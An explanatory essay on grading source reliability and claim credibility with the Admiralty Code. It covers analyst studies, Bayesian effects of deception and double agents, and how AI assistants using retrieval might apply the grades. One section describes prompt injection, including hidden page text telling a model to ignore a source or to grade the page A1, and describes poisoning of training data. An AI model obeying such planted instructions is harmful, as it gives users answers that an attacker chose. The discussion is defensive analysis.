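# Grading source reliability and claim credibility in AI outputs when inputs may be deceptive

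## What does it mean to grade a source and a claim separately?

The Admiralty Code grades each intelligence report with a letter and a number. The letter, from A to F, records source reliability, which is how far a reader can trust the source in general, judging mainly from its past reports. The number, from 1 to 6, records claim credibility, which is how likely the particular claim is to be true given everything else known. Official documents call this information credibility, and some older texts call it accuracy. A report marked B2 comes from a usually reliable source and is probably true. NATO and many police forces and intelligence agencies use the system. The person who assigns the grade is often not the analyst who relies on it.

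AI systems now do some of the same work. An assistant with a search tool reads pages written by strangers, decides which claims to accept, and writes an answer. Some of those pages will be wrong, and someone may have planted a few of them to deceive. Should the assistant judge the source and the claim separately, as intelligence services try to, and should it show the reader both judgments?

The code comes from British naval intelligence in the Second World War. Ewen Montagu, who served there, credited it to John Godfrey, the wartime Director of Naval Intelligence. Pangea Research's *The Admiralty Code / NATO 6x6 System*, a newsletter guide for analysts, dates it to 1939, citing Donald McLachlan's history *Room 39*. The guide says the director needed something shorter than a paragraph of caveats for each of the many reports arriving from ships, agents and allied services. The idea spread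 well beyond the navy, and British police have used a variant, the 5x5x5 system, that adds a third grade for how sensitively officers must handle the information.

### The twelve levels

The fullest official wording is in *STANAG 2511*, a NATO standard on intelligence reports dated January 2003. For the source it sets these levels:

| Grade | Official label | What the standard requires |
|---|---|---|
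| A | Completely reliable | A "tried and trusted source which can be depended upon with confidence" |
| B | Usually reliable | Past success, but "some element of doubt in a particular case" |
| C | Fairly reliable | Occasional past use, enough to support "some degree of confidence" |
| D | Not usually reliable | Past use in which the source "proved more often than not unreliable" |
| E | Unreliable | Past use in which the source "proved unworthy of any confidence" |
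| F | Reliability cannot be judged | No past use |

For the claim, the comparison is with what the service already knows about the "target", meaning whoever or whatever the report concerns:

| Grade | Official label | What the standard requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confirmed by other sources | Certainty that the report comes from a different source than the information already held |
| 2 | Probably true | No guarantee of independence, but earlier reports good enough and numerous enough to establish the likelihood |
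| 3 | Possibly true | Too little confirmation for a 2, but no conflict with the target's known behaviour |
| 4 | Doubtful | A tendency to conflict with the target's known behaviour |
| 5 | Improbable | Positive contradiction of earlier reports, or marked conflict with established behaviour |
| 6 | Truth cannot be judged | No basis for comparison with any known behaviour; a last resort |

The grades F and 6 mark a source or claim that can't yet be judged, so they are not the lowest grades on their scales. A new source gets an F, while an E is for one that has failed before. Similarly, a claim gets a 6 when there is no existing information to compare it with, and a 5 when existing information counts against it. *The Admiralty Code* (Hanson, 2015), a paper that recommends the system to students, treats F6 evidence as not yet on the scale. Practitioners sometimes blur this distinction. Pangea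 Research would give a 4 to a tip about crime in an area where the police have no other coverage, but under the 2003 wording the same tip gets a 6, since there is nothing for it to conflict with. The choice affects what the reader does next, because a 4 is a reason to discount the tip and a 6 is a reason to find out more.

The number scale also measures both how well a claim fits what the service already believes (levels 3, 4 and 5) and where the report came from (level 1). A claim that nobody doubts can therefore miss a 1 because nobody has found a second source. The official wording of level 1 has varied. A draft CIA paper (1964), part of Sherman Kent's work on the vocabulary of intelligence estimates, defines it as confirmation by other "independent or reliable" sources, which, read literally, would let a respected source count even if it had copied the first one. NATO's *Allied Joint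 Doctrine for Intelligence Procedures*, in a draft from the 2010s, drops confirmation from the label and calls a 1 "Completely credible". The 2003 version is the strictest of the three and the most useful when somebody may be passing along a lie.

Kent had a separate complaint: "possibly true" sits in the middle of a scale of odds, but he wanted writers to reserve "possible" for things on which nobody could put odds. The letter grade C is also ambiguous. The standard describes a C source as one with occasional past use, so the grade may mean a middling record or a short one.

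### Why the two ratings must be independent

*STANAG 2511* tells graders to consider reliability and credibility independently, and it allows any combination of letter and number. The later NATO draft gives the purpose as stopping either rating from influencing the other. A source's record summarises past reports but doesn't establish whether today's is true. A careful informant can be fooled, and a habitual liar may tell the truth when it serves their interests, so A5 and E1 are both legitimate grades. If graders base the number on the letter, the number adds no information, and a reader who treats it as a second opinion will count the source's reputation twice.

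The source and claim grades are independent for any one report. Over time, though, a source's letter grade depends on how its claims turn out, because its record consists of earlier claims and whether they proved true. Hanson describes how this works for a B5, a very surprising claim from a normally reliable source. The inquirer keeps an open mind and waits. If the claim proves wrong, it counts as one error against the source, and a few more will lower the B to a C. For an E2, a plausible claim from a source known to be untrustworthy, he suggests looking closely at why the source is talking.

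Hanson's main example shows how letting the source's letter grade determine the claim's number grade can do harm. In November 1941 the Australian cruiser HMAS *Sydney* disappeared off Western Australia with her whole crew. The only witnesses were German sailors from the *Kormoran*, a raider disguised as a Dutch merchant ship. They told their interrogators that the *Sydney* had come alongside, that they had opened fire at about 1,000 yards, and that they last saw her burning on the horizon. They had a motive to lie, because the interrogators had threatened them with war crimes charges. Hanson thinks they might have rated a D or an E as sources.

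The Germans' claims that the *Sydney* had come close and had sunk with no survivors also looked doubtful on their merits. Australian procedure was to identify suspicious ships from a safe distance, and modern warships hardly ever sank without survivors unless their magazines blew up. Those two claims get a very low credibility rating. Many of the others were plausible but impossible to check, which puts them at 3 at best. The German captain's account of where his own ship sank seems to belong in that group, because nothing known at the time contradicted it. But people distrusted him, took the position for a ruse, and searched far away from it. In March 2008 searchers found both wrecks in the area the Germans had indicated. The two claims with the lowest ratings were also true. A 5 means that a claim fits poorly with what the graders know at the time, which may not be much.

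None of this explains how to choose a grade. In *Information evaluation*, a study of six analysts in the Western Australian police, Joseph and Corkill (2011) point out that the Admiralty scale is only a tool for recording evaluations. Hanson partly fills the gap by asking about a source's reputation, motive and competence. Competence includes such things as how close a witness stood and how tired he was. The NATO draft adds access, meaning whether the source was in a position to know. Motive is hard to fit into the letter grade. Hanson rates how reliable a source is expected to be on this occasion, so a new reason to lie would lower the letter even if the source's record were spotless. The 2003 standard considers only the record, which keeps the letter stable from report to report but means the analyst has to note the new motive elsewhere.

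### The port on Friday

Suppose someone asks an AI assistant whether a port will close on Friday. The assistant finds a notice on the port authority's website denying any closure. It also finds three news pages reporting that the port will close. All three pages trace back to one post by an anonymous account.

The assistant grades the post first because all the evidence for a closure depends on it. It has never seen the account before, so it grades the source F. An E would imply a history of failure that nobody has observed. The assistant then compares the claim with what it knows about the port, which is open nearly every Friday, and with the authority's denial. The claim tends to conflict with both, so it gets a 4. If the assistant had nothing to compare the claim with, the number would be 6 and the post would be graded F6. A strict grader could argue for a 5 because the authority's notice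 directly contradicts the post. A 4 seems fairer, since ports do close at short notice for storms and strikes, and an authority may have commercial reasons to deny a closure until the last moment.

Suppose the port authority's past announcements have been accurate except once last year, when it denied a closure and shut the gates the next morning. That record makes it a B. The claim in its notice, that the port will stay open, fits the usual Friday pattern and the published berth schedule, which lists ships for that day. The authority publishes the schedule itself, so the assistant cannot treat it as independent confirmation, and the claim gets a 2. The authority's B does not affect the 2, so the same denial from an unknown account, judged against the same schedule and Friday pattern, would be an F2.

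The remaining sources are three news pages, one from a regional newspaper with a good record and two from sites that mostly repost. All three repeat the anonymous account's post and add nothing to it, so they should not be counted as three outlets against one. The newspaper's good record is a reason to believe that it copied the post accurately, but not a reason to believe the post. The source for the claim about the port is therefore the anonymous account, and its reliability letter is F.

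The three pages don't improve the credibility number, because they all repeat one report. A 1 requires certainty that the information came from a different source, and here the assistant can be certain that it didn't. A hasty grader might give a 2, since that level covers reports whose independence can't be guaranteed and lets their quantity count. But the assistant knows these pages aren't independent. NATO calls the general problem circular reporting, which in its account can happen without anyone lying. Many intermediaries retransmit a single-source report, and it comes back looking like several.

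| Item | What it asserts | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Port authority's notice | The port will stay open | B2 |
| Anonymous post | The port will close | F4 |
| Three news pages | The port will close | F4, the same report as the post |

The assistant could raise the closure claim's credibility grade only with corroboration, meaning support from sources that did not get the claim from one another. Suppose the tugboat crews' union, which has never heard of the post, announces a strike that will shut the port on Friday. The closure claim now earns a 1. The account that posted it is still unknown, so the post becomes an F1. The authority's denial drops to a 5, but the authority keeps its B for now. Calculating how far these grades should move someone's belief that the port will close requires more information than the letters and numbers contain.

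### Calibration and discrimination

When an assistant answers "85% likely to stay open," it states a probability, and its probabilities can be judged separately on calibration and discrimination. They are well calibrated if they match outcomes, so that about 70% of the claims given 70% turn out to be true. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to true claims than to false ones, whether or not the numbers are right.

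Take ten claims about port closures, of which five are true, and three assistants that each put a probability on all ten.

| Assistant | Probabilities given | Calibrated? | Discriminates? |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50% to all ten; five are true | Yes | Not at all |
| Y | 90% to five, all true; 60% to five, all false | No | Perfectly |
| Z | 80% to five, four of them true; 20% to five, one of them true | Yes | Fairly well |

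X is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone plan a delivery. Y's numbers are wrong, since none of its 60% claims came true, but a user who knew this pattern could read 90% as yes and 60% as no and never make a mistake. Relabelling the numbers in this way can often fix poor calibration, but poor discrimination is much harder to fix, and deception is more likely to damage discrimination than calibration. If a planted page leads an assistant to rank a false claim above a true one, lowering all its percentages still leaves the false claim ranked higher.

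### How deceptive material gets in

The most familiar route is a false document. Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the model looks up documents and answers from them. Anyone who can get a page into the search results can put a claim in front of the model. In the port case, a freight speculator who would profit from a closure scare might write the anonymous post and run the three news pages himself. Intelligence services face a similar situation, and the NATO draft warns analysts that they are a primary target for hostile deception. Both grades can be applied here because the document has a source of some sort and makes a claim.

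A page can also carry hidden instructions to the model, an attack usually called prompt injection. For example, white text on a white background, invisible to human visitors, might tell the model to ignore the port authority and answer that the port is closed. An instruction is neither true nor false, so it can't be given a credibility number. It can also target the grading itself by telling the model to rate the page A1. Because grades can't protect against this attack, the system must treat whatever it retrieves as material to assess and never follow instructions it contains.

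The third route is training. A model learns from an enormous body of text, and an attacker can plant material there. (This is usually called poisoning, a term that also covers planting documents where a model will retrieve them.) Suppose the planted text has taught the model that this port always shuts on the last Friday of the month. The model may repeat that with no document in view, and then there is no source to give a letter to. The number becomes less reliable too, because claim credibility means fit with everything else known, and part of what the model "knows" came from the attacker. The model might mark the authority's honest notice down to a 4 because it conflicts with the false pattern.

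### One expression of certainty, or two grades

An AI answer usually carries a single expression of certainty, such as "probably" or a percentage, or none at all. In intelligence doctrine, each incoming report gets a letter for the source and a number for the claim. The finished assessment gets a probability, for which the NATO draft uses bands such as "Likely" for 60% to 90%, and it can also carry a confidence level. High confidence requires good information from several kinds of collection, while low confidence goes with fragmentary information or collectors of dubious reliability. The pages an AI assistant retrieves correspond to the incoming reports, and its answer corresponds to the assessment. An AI system could therefore grade sources and claims internally as it reads, without showing the grades to the user, or it could include them in its answer.

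There is a good argument for reporting only one number, the probability that the claim is true. A haulier deciding whether to send a truck on Friday needs to know how likely the gates are to be open. If the assistant has weighed its sources properly, that probability already accounts for their reliability, and reporting reliability separately could lead the haulier to discount for it twice.

The case for separate grades is that a single number hides differences that affect what to do next. An answer of 50% might mean that two well-placed sources contradict each other, or that the assistant found only one anonymous post. The haulier could ring the port and the union about the discrepancy in the first case, but should keep looking in the second. A haulier who remembers last year's false denial can correct an overgenerous B, but he can't correct an 85% without seeing what went into it. If someone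 later exposes the anonymous account as a fraud, a system that recorded the source of each claim can find everything else it accepted from that account.

Those gains depend on sources with track records, and the web has too few of them. Pangea Research reports that F6 is the most common grade in work with open sources, and that a long-established account with a verified identity gets the same F as one created this morning. Hanson warns that an inquirer cautious enough to mark everything between A1 and E5 as uncertain never makes an error but probably never makes a decision either. If an assistant graded most of what it read F6, the grades would be accurate but wouldn't help the haulier decide whether to send the truck.

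## Do trained analysts keep the two ratings apart?

Most trained analysts don't keep the two ratings apart, judging by experiments that began in the 1960s. When analysts assign a grade, they may let the letter for source reliability decide the number for claim credibility. People reading the grade can also fail to keep the ratings separate, because the Admiralty Code includes no explanation of how a letter and a number combine.

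### Assigning the grades

*Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (Samet, 1975) summarises a study by Baker, McKendry and Mace (1968) of short battlefield reports from a US Army field exercise. Fewer than half of the reports carried any rating. Among those that did, 87% had a letter and a number from the same step of the two scales (A1, B2, C3 and so on down to F6), and B2 alone made up 74%.

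Some of those B2 ratings would appear even if graders picked the letter and the number separately, because they favored both B and 2. Suppose every mismatched rating contained either a B or a 2, which is the assumption most favorable to this explanation. Then B and 2 would each appear on about 80% of the rated reports, and pairing letters with numbers at random would produce a B2 about 65% of the time. A preference for the second-highest grade could therefore explain most of the B2s but not all of them. The rest appeared because the letters and numbers were correlated.

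In a follow-up, Baker and Mace compared the ratings of officers on an intelligence course with the approved answer, or "school solution". The officers' letters differed from it about 15% of the time and their numbers about 49% of the time. Giving them a flow diagram of simple questions made no difference. The approved answer is also an opinion, so differing from it may not be an error. Still, the number seems much harder to assign than the letter. A grader can look up a source's record, but judging a claim requires knowing what else is going on.

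Miron, Patten and Halpin (1978) examined whether intelligence personnel perceive reliability and accuracy (the army's name for claim credibility) as separate qualities. According to the Army Research Institute's *Abstracts of ARI Research Publications, FY 1978* (1980), they had 21 trained and 34 untrained people rate 40 intelligence reports on 50 scales, including the two official ones, and then analyzed how the scales related to one another. Participants did not distinguish reliability from accuracy. They instead judged reports on three qualities, which the researchers tentatively called accuracy, relevance and directness. The researchers suggested building new scales around those three.

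Halpin, Moses and Johnson (1978) checked that result with two groups of 28 captains and the same 50 scales. One group read messages from the Battle of the Bulge, and the other read messages from an invented conflict. In both groups, the two main factors were whether the message was true and whether it mattered. Directness was no longer a main factor, and no separate judgment about the source appeared. This is limited evidence that the captains confused the two ratings, because if the better sources in a set of messages also send the truer reports, even a careful reader's ratings of source and claim will rise and fall together.

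### Reading the grades

Samet studied the other end of the process with 37 army captains who were close to finishing a career course for intelligence officers. Twenty-one had used the ratings before, typically for about a year. Forty-nine officers attended both sessions, but he dropped 12 because some of their answers were incoherent, so his results describe the more careful three-quarters of the group.

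In one task, the captains had to imagine that the enemy was about to attack one of two camps and judge which attack was more likely from two conflicting reports. For example, a report graded A3 might name camp X, while a report graded C1 named camp Y. In each of the 100 pairs, one report had the better letter and the other had the better number. The captains chose the report with the better number 72% of the time in the first session and 78% of the time two weeks later. Only one captain preferred the better letter in most pairs in both sessions.

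In another task, the captains imagined that a computer fault had deleted half of each grade. They saw either the letter or the number and estimated the chance of each possible value for the missing half. Ten of the 37 gave every value the same chance whatever they saw, and Samet counts these ten as treating the scales as independent. The other 27 expected the two halves to match. When shown a C, they thought 3 was the most likely number, and the other numbers less likely the further they were from 3.

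Samet also asked directly for probabilities. The captains imagined a report that the enemy would attack their camp tomorrow, and for each combination of grades they gave the chance that the attack would come. These are the average answers:

| Claim grade | Source A | Source B | Source C | Source D | Source E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 92% | 87% | 81% | 75% |
| 2 | 86% | 81% | 74% | 64% | 56% |
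| 3 | 74% | 67% | 60% | 48% | 40% |
| 4 | 55% | 48% | 42% | 32% | 24% |
| 5 | 38% | 31% | 25% | 19% | 14% |

Moving from 1 to 5 with the same source lowers the probability by 61 points on average, while moving from A to E with the same number lowers it by 28. One step on the number scale therefore changes the probability about as much as two steps on the letter scale. The captains gave an E1 twice the probability of an A5, so they considered a well-confirmed claim from an unreliable source more likely to be true than an implausible claim from a trusted one.

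*From Unreliable Sources*, an essay that applies the philosophy of testimony to intelligence work, repeats a complaint by Capet and Revault-d'Allonnes that the system gives no guidance on what to do when a B3 report contradicts a C2. The averages from Samet's captains, 74% for a C2 and 67% for a B3, suggest that they would have tended to favor the C2.

Individual captains ranked the grades in much the same order but disagreed a good deal about how probable each grade made a report. Samet compared every pair of officers and found an average correlation of 0.89 between their rankings of the 25 combinations, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But one captain put the chance that a "fairly reliable" source was right at 40% and another put it at 80%, and estimates for "possibly true" had the same spread. The captains could consult the field manual's definitions as they answered, so forgetting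 them can't fully explain the disagreement. A commander who receives a C3 report can be fairly sure that it is worse than a B2, but has little idea how probable the grader thought it was.

In *Meta-informational cue inconsistency and judgment of information accuracy*, Mandel, Irwin and colleagues (2023) reported two small experiments with 57 intelligence analysts. They showed analysts a grade on its own, asked how likely information with that grade was to be accurate, and later repeated some of the questions. This time, analysts did not give the number more weight than the letter. They also seemed to answer less consistently when the two ratings were badly mismatched, as in A5 and E1, than when they matched, as in A1 and E5. That would be a serious defect, because having two ratings is most useful when they disagree.

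The finding about stability did not hold up well. Two follow-up experiments, one with 74 Canadian and British analysts and one with 175 members of the public, scored the gap between a person's first and second answers differently. The old rule tended to give low error scores to pairs of answers near 0% or 100%, which people tend to give for matched grades like A1 and E5. Under the new rule, which mildly penalizes extreme answers, participants in both experiments read moderately mismatched grades, such as A3 or C5, most consistently. The analysts read matched grades least consistently. The researchers then rescored the 2023 data and again found the lowest error for moderate mismatches.

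It is unclear whether the old result is entirely an artefact. A fairer comparison uses grades that all draw middling answers, so neither rule favours one of them. In the 2023 data, analysts were more consistent about C3 than about E1, but the difference between C3 and A5 could have been due to chance.

The follow-up also showed that the wording of a question changes which grade people rely on. Analysts rated information graded E1 as slightly more likely to be accurate than information graded A5, but they rated the A5 information as more trustworthy. The public also found the A5 information more trustworthy, but didn't rate the two differently on accuracy. Both questions were about the information, but the word "trustworthy" apparently drew people's attention to the letter, which grades the source.

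This may help explain why Samet's captains relied so heavily on the number. Samet gave them a concrete event and asked whether it would happen, while the later experiments asked about grades with no report attached. Analysts have a report in front of them, so Samet's set-up is closer to their job, although his participants were less experienced than many analysts.

### Vague criteria and the safe B2

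Irwin and Mandel (2019), in *Improving information evaluation for intelligence production*, blame the method more than the people using it. They argue that standard evaluation systems hide subjective judgment when they should guide it. To give a report a letter grade, the grader has to decide how often "usually" is. Later readers can't see that decision, and the letter looks like a measurement.

*From Unreliable Sources* repeats several of their more specific objections. The NATO criteria for reliability don't distinguish a source who saw something from one who heard about it, or account for whether the source was competent to judge it. Rating a source with a single letter also treats reliability as a stable trait, when it may change with the subject of the report and the circumstances of its collection. A dock worker might be reliable about which ships are in port but not about what their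 owners intend.

Irwin and Mandel also offer an explanation for why B2 is so common. They call it the "accountability sweet spot" because it lets graders tell superiors that a report is worth having without sounding overconfident. If the report turns out to be false, the grader said only that the source was "usually" reliable and the information "probably" true. This is a plausible explanation for the 74% in the army exercise, but most of the reports could also have been fairly good. Distinguishing between these explanations would require checking the grades against what had happened.

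Irwin and Mandel want flexible guidelines suited to the context instead of one rigid scale. They recommend that evaluators state the likelihood that information is accurate as a numerical probability. They also want the people who collect information to work with the analysts who use it. This makes sense because the collector knows how the source behaved and the analyst knows what else has come in. Finally, they recommend that evaluators revisit their judgments as new information arrives. A report that deserves a 3 at first may deserve a 1 a few days later.

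Context-sensitive guidance would probably consist largely of questions. *From Unreliable Sources* suggests asking whether the source has obvious biases, what the source expected to observe, and what the source thinks the service wants to hear. These are better questions than "Is this source usually reliable?" because a grader can answer them from facts. But they may not fix the problem, since Baker and Mace's flow diagram also consisted of questions and didn't improve anyone's ratings. Flexible guidelines would also make grades from different offices harder to compare, and an organisation that exchanges thousands of reports with its allies needs some common shorthand.

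The old system has other points in its favour. Assigning the letter requires somebody to ask where a report came from and to track how that source performs. The task also seems manageable, since the officers in Baker and Mace's study matched the approved letter about 85% of the time. More than 80% of the captains in Samet's study blamed any problems on officers who rated or interpreted reports badly, not on the scales. Samet disagreed, noting that even the captains with experience of the ratings scored only 71% on a quiz about the wording of the labels. He thought officers who had learned the system were inclined to defend it.

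### Is independence the right ideal?

Samet asked the 37 captains whether they could judge the source and the claim independently, and 24 said no. He concluded that neither logic nor evidence supports the assumption that the two ratings are independent. His conclusion is right in only one of the two senses that "independent" can have here.

Letters and numbers should correlate even when graders assign them separately, so it would be strange to want the ratings to be independent in the sense that knowing a report's letter doesn't help you predict its number. Suppose A sources are right nine times in ten and D sources three times in ten. A grader who never sees the letters, and who assigns numbers only by checking each claim against other reports, will still give the A sources more 1s and 2s, because true claims are easier to confirm. If the letters and numbers in a large archive were uncorrelated,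 at least one of the scales would be failing to track the truth. The ten captains who gave every missing number an equal chance were following the manual literally, as Samet says, but the other 27 had the more sensible expectation.

Independence can also mean that the grader doesn't use the letter as a reason for choosing the number. In defending the captains, Samet points out that when nothing is known about a report except who sent it, the source's record is the best available guide to whether it is true. That is a sound way to form a belief, but graders shouldn't use it to choose the number, because a claim with nothing to compare it with should get a 6. A grader who reasons from "usually reliable" to "probably true" writes B2 instead of B6, and the reader takes the 2 to mean that other information supports the claim.

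Samet's data allow a rough estimate of the harm. Besides the combinations in the table above, he asked the captains about reports that carried a letter and no number at all. Setting those answers beside the ones for matched grades shows what happens when a grader simply copies the letter across:

| Source | Letter alone | Letter with the matching number | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 86% | 96% (A1) | +10 points |
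| B | 73% | 81% (B2) | +8 points |
| C | 57% | 60% (C3) | +3 points |
| D | 36% | 32% (D4) | −4 points |
| E | 18% | 14% (E5) | −4 points |

In every row, the copied number moves the reader's confidence further from 50%, although the grader has learned nothing new about the claim. The effect is largest for the most trusted sources, which is a problem when inputs may be deceptive because those are the sources an adversary would most like to use. If someone feeds a false story to an A source and the grader copies the A into a 1, the average captain's confidence in the story rises from 86% to 96%.

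A high share of matched grades in the army exercise doesn't prove that graders were copying one rating from the other, because honest grading also produces a correlation. An experimenter could test for copying by giving the same report to two groups of graders and telling one group that it came from an A source and the other that it came from a D. If graders keep the ratings apart, the average number should be the same in both groups. In daily work, a service could reduce copying by having one person assign the letter and another, who hasn't seen it, assign the number.

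### One probability instead of two grades

Samet proposed replacing the two grades with a single figure, the likelihood that the report is true. The evaluator would estimate it from all the available information, including the source's record, reports that agree or conflict, the general situation, and the time and place. He argued that people already rely mostly on the credibility number when they read the two ratings together, and that the ratings are often correlated.

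The idea had some support at the time. NATO military analysts had argued in 1970 that a quantitative system would suit both manual and automated procedures and be equally understandable in every language of the alliance. Twenty-one of Samet's captains favoured a single scale and 16 opposed it. When the captains were asked which half of the existing grade they would keep if they could keep only one, all but two chose the number.

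*From Unreliable Sources* makes a similar complaint but proposes a different remedy. It argues that the letter and the number are both inputs to Bayes' rule, but the Admiralty Code only lists them side by side and leaves the reader to combine them. Samet's captains show how much the results vary when readers do this by intuition. On this view, recording two separate quantities is reasonable as long as someone then combines them properly.

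When each report carries only a single probability, an analyst can't tell whether several reports corroborate each other. Two reports of the same planned attack, each marked 70%, could both come from one informant, so the analyst still needs to know who the sources were.

Samet's proposal can cope with this because it keeps the source information. He wanted the service to maintain a measured estimate of each source's reliability and revise it as evidence accumulated, perhaps with separate estimates for different kinds of information. Managers could use these records to decide which sources to rely on for collection, and an analyst with nothing else to go on could use a source's latest figure as the best guess for a new report. A number in the source's file would therefore replace the letter on each report. Each report would have to stay linked to its source, which is easy in a computer system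 but harder when agencies hide their informants' identities from one another.

He was less sure that evaluators could give well-calibrated probabilities. He expected "formidable problems" in getting them to do so, and suggested training them with regular feedback on their results. Such feedback is hard to give under the existing system because the code doesn't specify how often information graded B2 should turn out to be true.

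## How should a source's record change belief in its claim, and what does deception do to the calculation?

Suppose an intelligence service kept the records that Samet wanted, and knew that one informant was right about yes-or-no questions 90% of the time. The informant now says an attack will come tomorrow. How much this should raise the service's belief in an attack depends on how likely an attack seemed beforehand, and on how often the informant would say this if no attack were coming.

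### The rule for an honest source

Let r be the source's accuracy, meaning the share of yes-or-no questions it gets right. If a claim is true, the source asserts it with probability r. If the claim is false, the source asserts it by mistake with probability 1 − r. The likelihood ratio is therefore r/(1 − r): the report is that many times more probable if its claim is true than if it is false. Under Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability in the light of evidence, the reader multiplies the odds by this ratio:

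posterior odds = prior odds × r/(1 − r)

Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 50% means odds of 1 and 90% means odds of 9. The informant's ratio is 0.9/0.1, or 9, so the report multiplies the odds of an attack by 9. If the service thought an attack was 50% likely before the report, it should now think it 90% likely. If it thought an attack was only 10% likely, the odds rise from 1/9 to 1, which is a probability of 50%. A source that is right 90% of the time therefore makes a claim 90% likely only if the claim was 50% likely to begin with.

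When r is 0.5, the ratio is 1, so the report should not change belief in the claim. When r is below 0.5, the report should lower it. McGrew (2025), in *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability*, considers a witness who tells the truth one time in ten about two equally likely outcomes. The probability of whatever he asserts drops from 50% to 10%. It drops because a yes-or-no question has only one false answer. If the same witness named the winning ticket in a 100-ticket lottery, his report would raise the probability that the ticket had won.

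A liar whose answers can reliably be reversed is probably rare, because one who learns that people are doing this can start mixing in the truth. *Intelligence Breakthroughs* (Bils, Judd and Smith, 2024) analyses a game between a "Target" and a "Spy" who may be watching it. The Target loses an amount c when it doesn't act in line with its real circumstances, but it also wants to mislead the Spy. Once the Target is certain that the Spy is watching, it acts honestly with probability (1 + c)/2. If c is 0.1, it acts honestly 55% of the time, so the Spy learns almost nothing whether it believes the Target's actions or reverses them.

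### Adding a deceiver

So far the source has only made mistakes. Now suppose there is a probability d that someone who wants to deceive the reader controls the source. The controller has the source assert the claim whenever it is false and never when it is true. A true claim then reaches the reader only through an uncontrolled source that gets it right, which has probability (1 − d)r. A false claim can come from an uncontrolled source that errs, with probability (1 − d)(1 − r), or from a controlled one, with probability d. This gives:

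likelihood ratio = (1 − d)r / ((1 − d)(1 − r) + d)

For a source with r = 0.9 and a claim with even prior odds, the results are:

| Chance of control (d) | Chance of the report if the claim is true | Chance of the report if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Belief after the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 9 | 0.90 |
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 2.6 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.8 | 0.45 |

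In the last row, the report is weak evidence against its own claim. For this source, a report stops supporting its claim when d reaches about 0.44. Even for a source that never makes an honest mistake, this happens when d reaches 0.5.

The possibility of deception also limits how much a better record helps. With d at 0.2, raising r from 0.9 to 1 increases the final belief only from 0.72 to 0.80. Even if d is just 0.05, the likelihood ratio can't exceed 19, however accurate the source is when nobody controls it.

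These figures assume a controller who would have kept quiet if the claim were true. But a freight speculator spreading a scare about a port closure would push the story whether or not the port was really closing. *Modeling Partially Reliable Information Sources* (Haenni and Hartmann, 2005) calls a source that always gives a positive report a "yes-man". If the controlled source is a yes-man, belief falls only to 0.77 at d = 0.2 and 0.63 at d = 0.5. It never drops below the prior, because a yes-man's report carries no information. Which calculation applies depends on what the controller would have said if the claim had been true.

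### Records that someone builds in order to spend

A source's record is good evidence about r but poor evidence about d, because a deceiver can build a good record to make a later lie believable. *From Unreliable Sources* describes an adversary who passes analysts a stream of true but unimportant reports, which they check and find accurate, and then slips in one very harmful lie. Analysts could protect themselves by counting only past claims of similar importance. But if a source has made very few of those, or none, its record is no guide to the present claim.

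Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, modelled the problem of deciding whether to trust someone whose motives are unknown. Such a person benefits from building a reputation by giving accurate and valuable information, and in some situations then benefits from exploiting it. Axelrod (1979), in *The rational timing of surprise*, looked at the decision from the deceiver's side. Using a double agent, a cracked code or a new weapon risks revealing it, so its owner must decide whether to use it now or save it for something more important. Years of telling the truth about minor matters are therefore consistent with a source being either honest or a well-run double agent.

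In the game that Bils and colleagues analyse, the stakes are the same in every round, and growing trust alone is enough to trigger betrayal. A Spy who is watching hides this by acting as if it knew nothing. Each round without a betrayal makes the Target less suspicious and more open, so the Spy has more to gain by using what it sees. When the Target's suspicion falls low enough, the Target becomes completely honest, and a watching Spy strikes with certainty. The Spy hides its knowledge rather than lying, but the controller of a double agent faces much the same choice between using trust now and saving it for later.

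A spotless record can be a sign of deception. Suppose honest sources are right 90% of the time, while a controller who is building trust ensures that every routine report is true. Twenty correct reports in a row are then about eight times as likely from a controlled source as from an honest one, so they should raise the estimated probability that the source is controlled from 5% to about 30%. This assumes that the reader knows how accurate honest sources are. Otherwise, twenty correct reports may just mean that the source is very good.

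The value of d therefore has to come mainly from the claim at hand, specifically from how much an adversary would gain if people believed it and whether that gain would be worth losing the source. Pope, Jøsang and McAnally, in *Formal Methods of Countering Deception and Misperception in Intelligence Analysis*, give the example of a former mafia hitman who informs reliably on some topics but not on any that might implicate his family. Similarly, a port authority has no reason to lie about its opening hours in an ordinary week, but it has one during a strike, when ships might divert to a rival port.

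Raising d for important claims also lowers belief in true warnings, since they are important claims too. In 1973 Israeli intelligence ignored human sources who reported that Egypt planned to attack. *From Unreliable Sources* blames analysts who fell back on their prior beliefs, but setting d too high would have had the same effect. With d at 0.5, a true warning from an excellent source makes the reader slightly less worried. It is safer to treat a high d as a reason to look for other evidence than to dismiss the report.

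In 1944, British intelligence used double agents with a record of true reports to make a lie more believable to the Germans. By then, according to Irregular Warfare Initiative's *D-Day's Bodyguard of Lies*, British counterintelligence believed it controlled every German spy in the country. These double agents had earned their German handlers' trust partly by sending true information that the British thought was safe to give away. The best known, Juan Pujol, code-named Garbo, even warned of the Normandy landings on the night they began, in a message his controllers had timed to arrive too late to help. Three days later he falsely reported that Normandy was a diversion and that the main attack would come near Calais.

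This was the harsher of the two kinds of control. The British had their agents name Calais because it was false, and would have had them name somewhere else if the Allies had planned to land there. A German handler who judged Garbo by his record would have had good reason to believe him.

### Corroboration and repetition

Additional sources protect against one bad source to the extent that they are independent. Suppose each of the three news pages in the port example has an r of 0.7, and the odds of a closure were even beforehand. If three reporters found out separately, their likelihood ratios multiply to (0.7/0.3)³, or 12.7, which gives a belief of 0.93. If all three pages copied one post, they count as a single report, and the belief is 0.70.

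Haenni and Hartmann trace the formula for N agreeing sources, rᴺ/(rᴺ + (1 − r)ᴺ), to the mathematician Laplace. It contains no prior probability, and it gives the same answers as Bayes' rule with even prior odds. Ports open on most Fridays, so the assistant should really start lower. It should also count the port authority's denial, which here has an r of 0.9:

| Situation | Belief in closure from three independent reports | Belief in closure from three copies |
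|---|---|---|
| Even prior odds | 93% | 70% |
| Even prior odds, and the authority denies it | 59% | 21% |
| Prior of 5%, no denial | 40% | 11% |

In the middle row, a haulier would probably keep the truck at home if the reports were independent and send it if they were copies.

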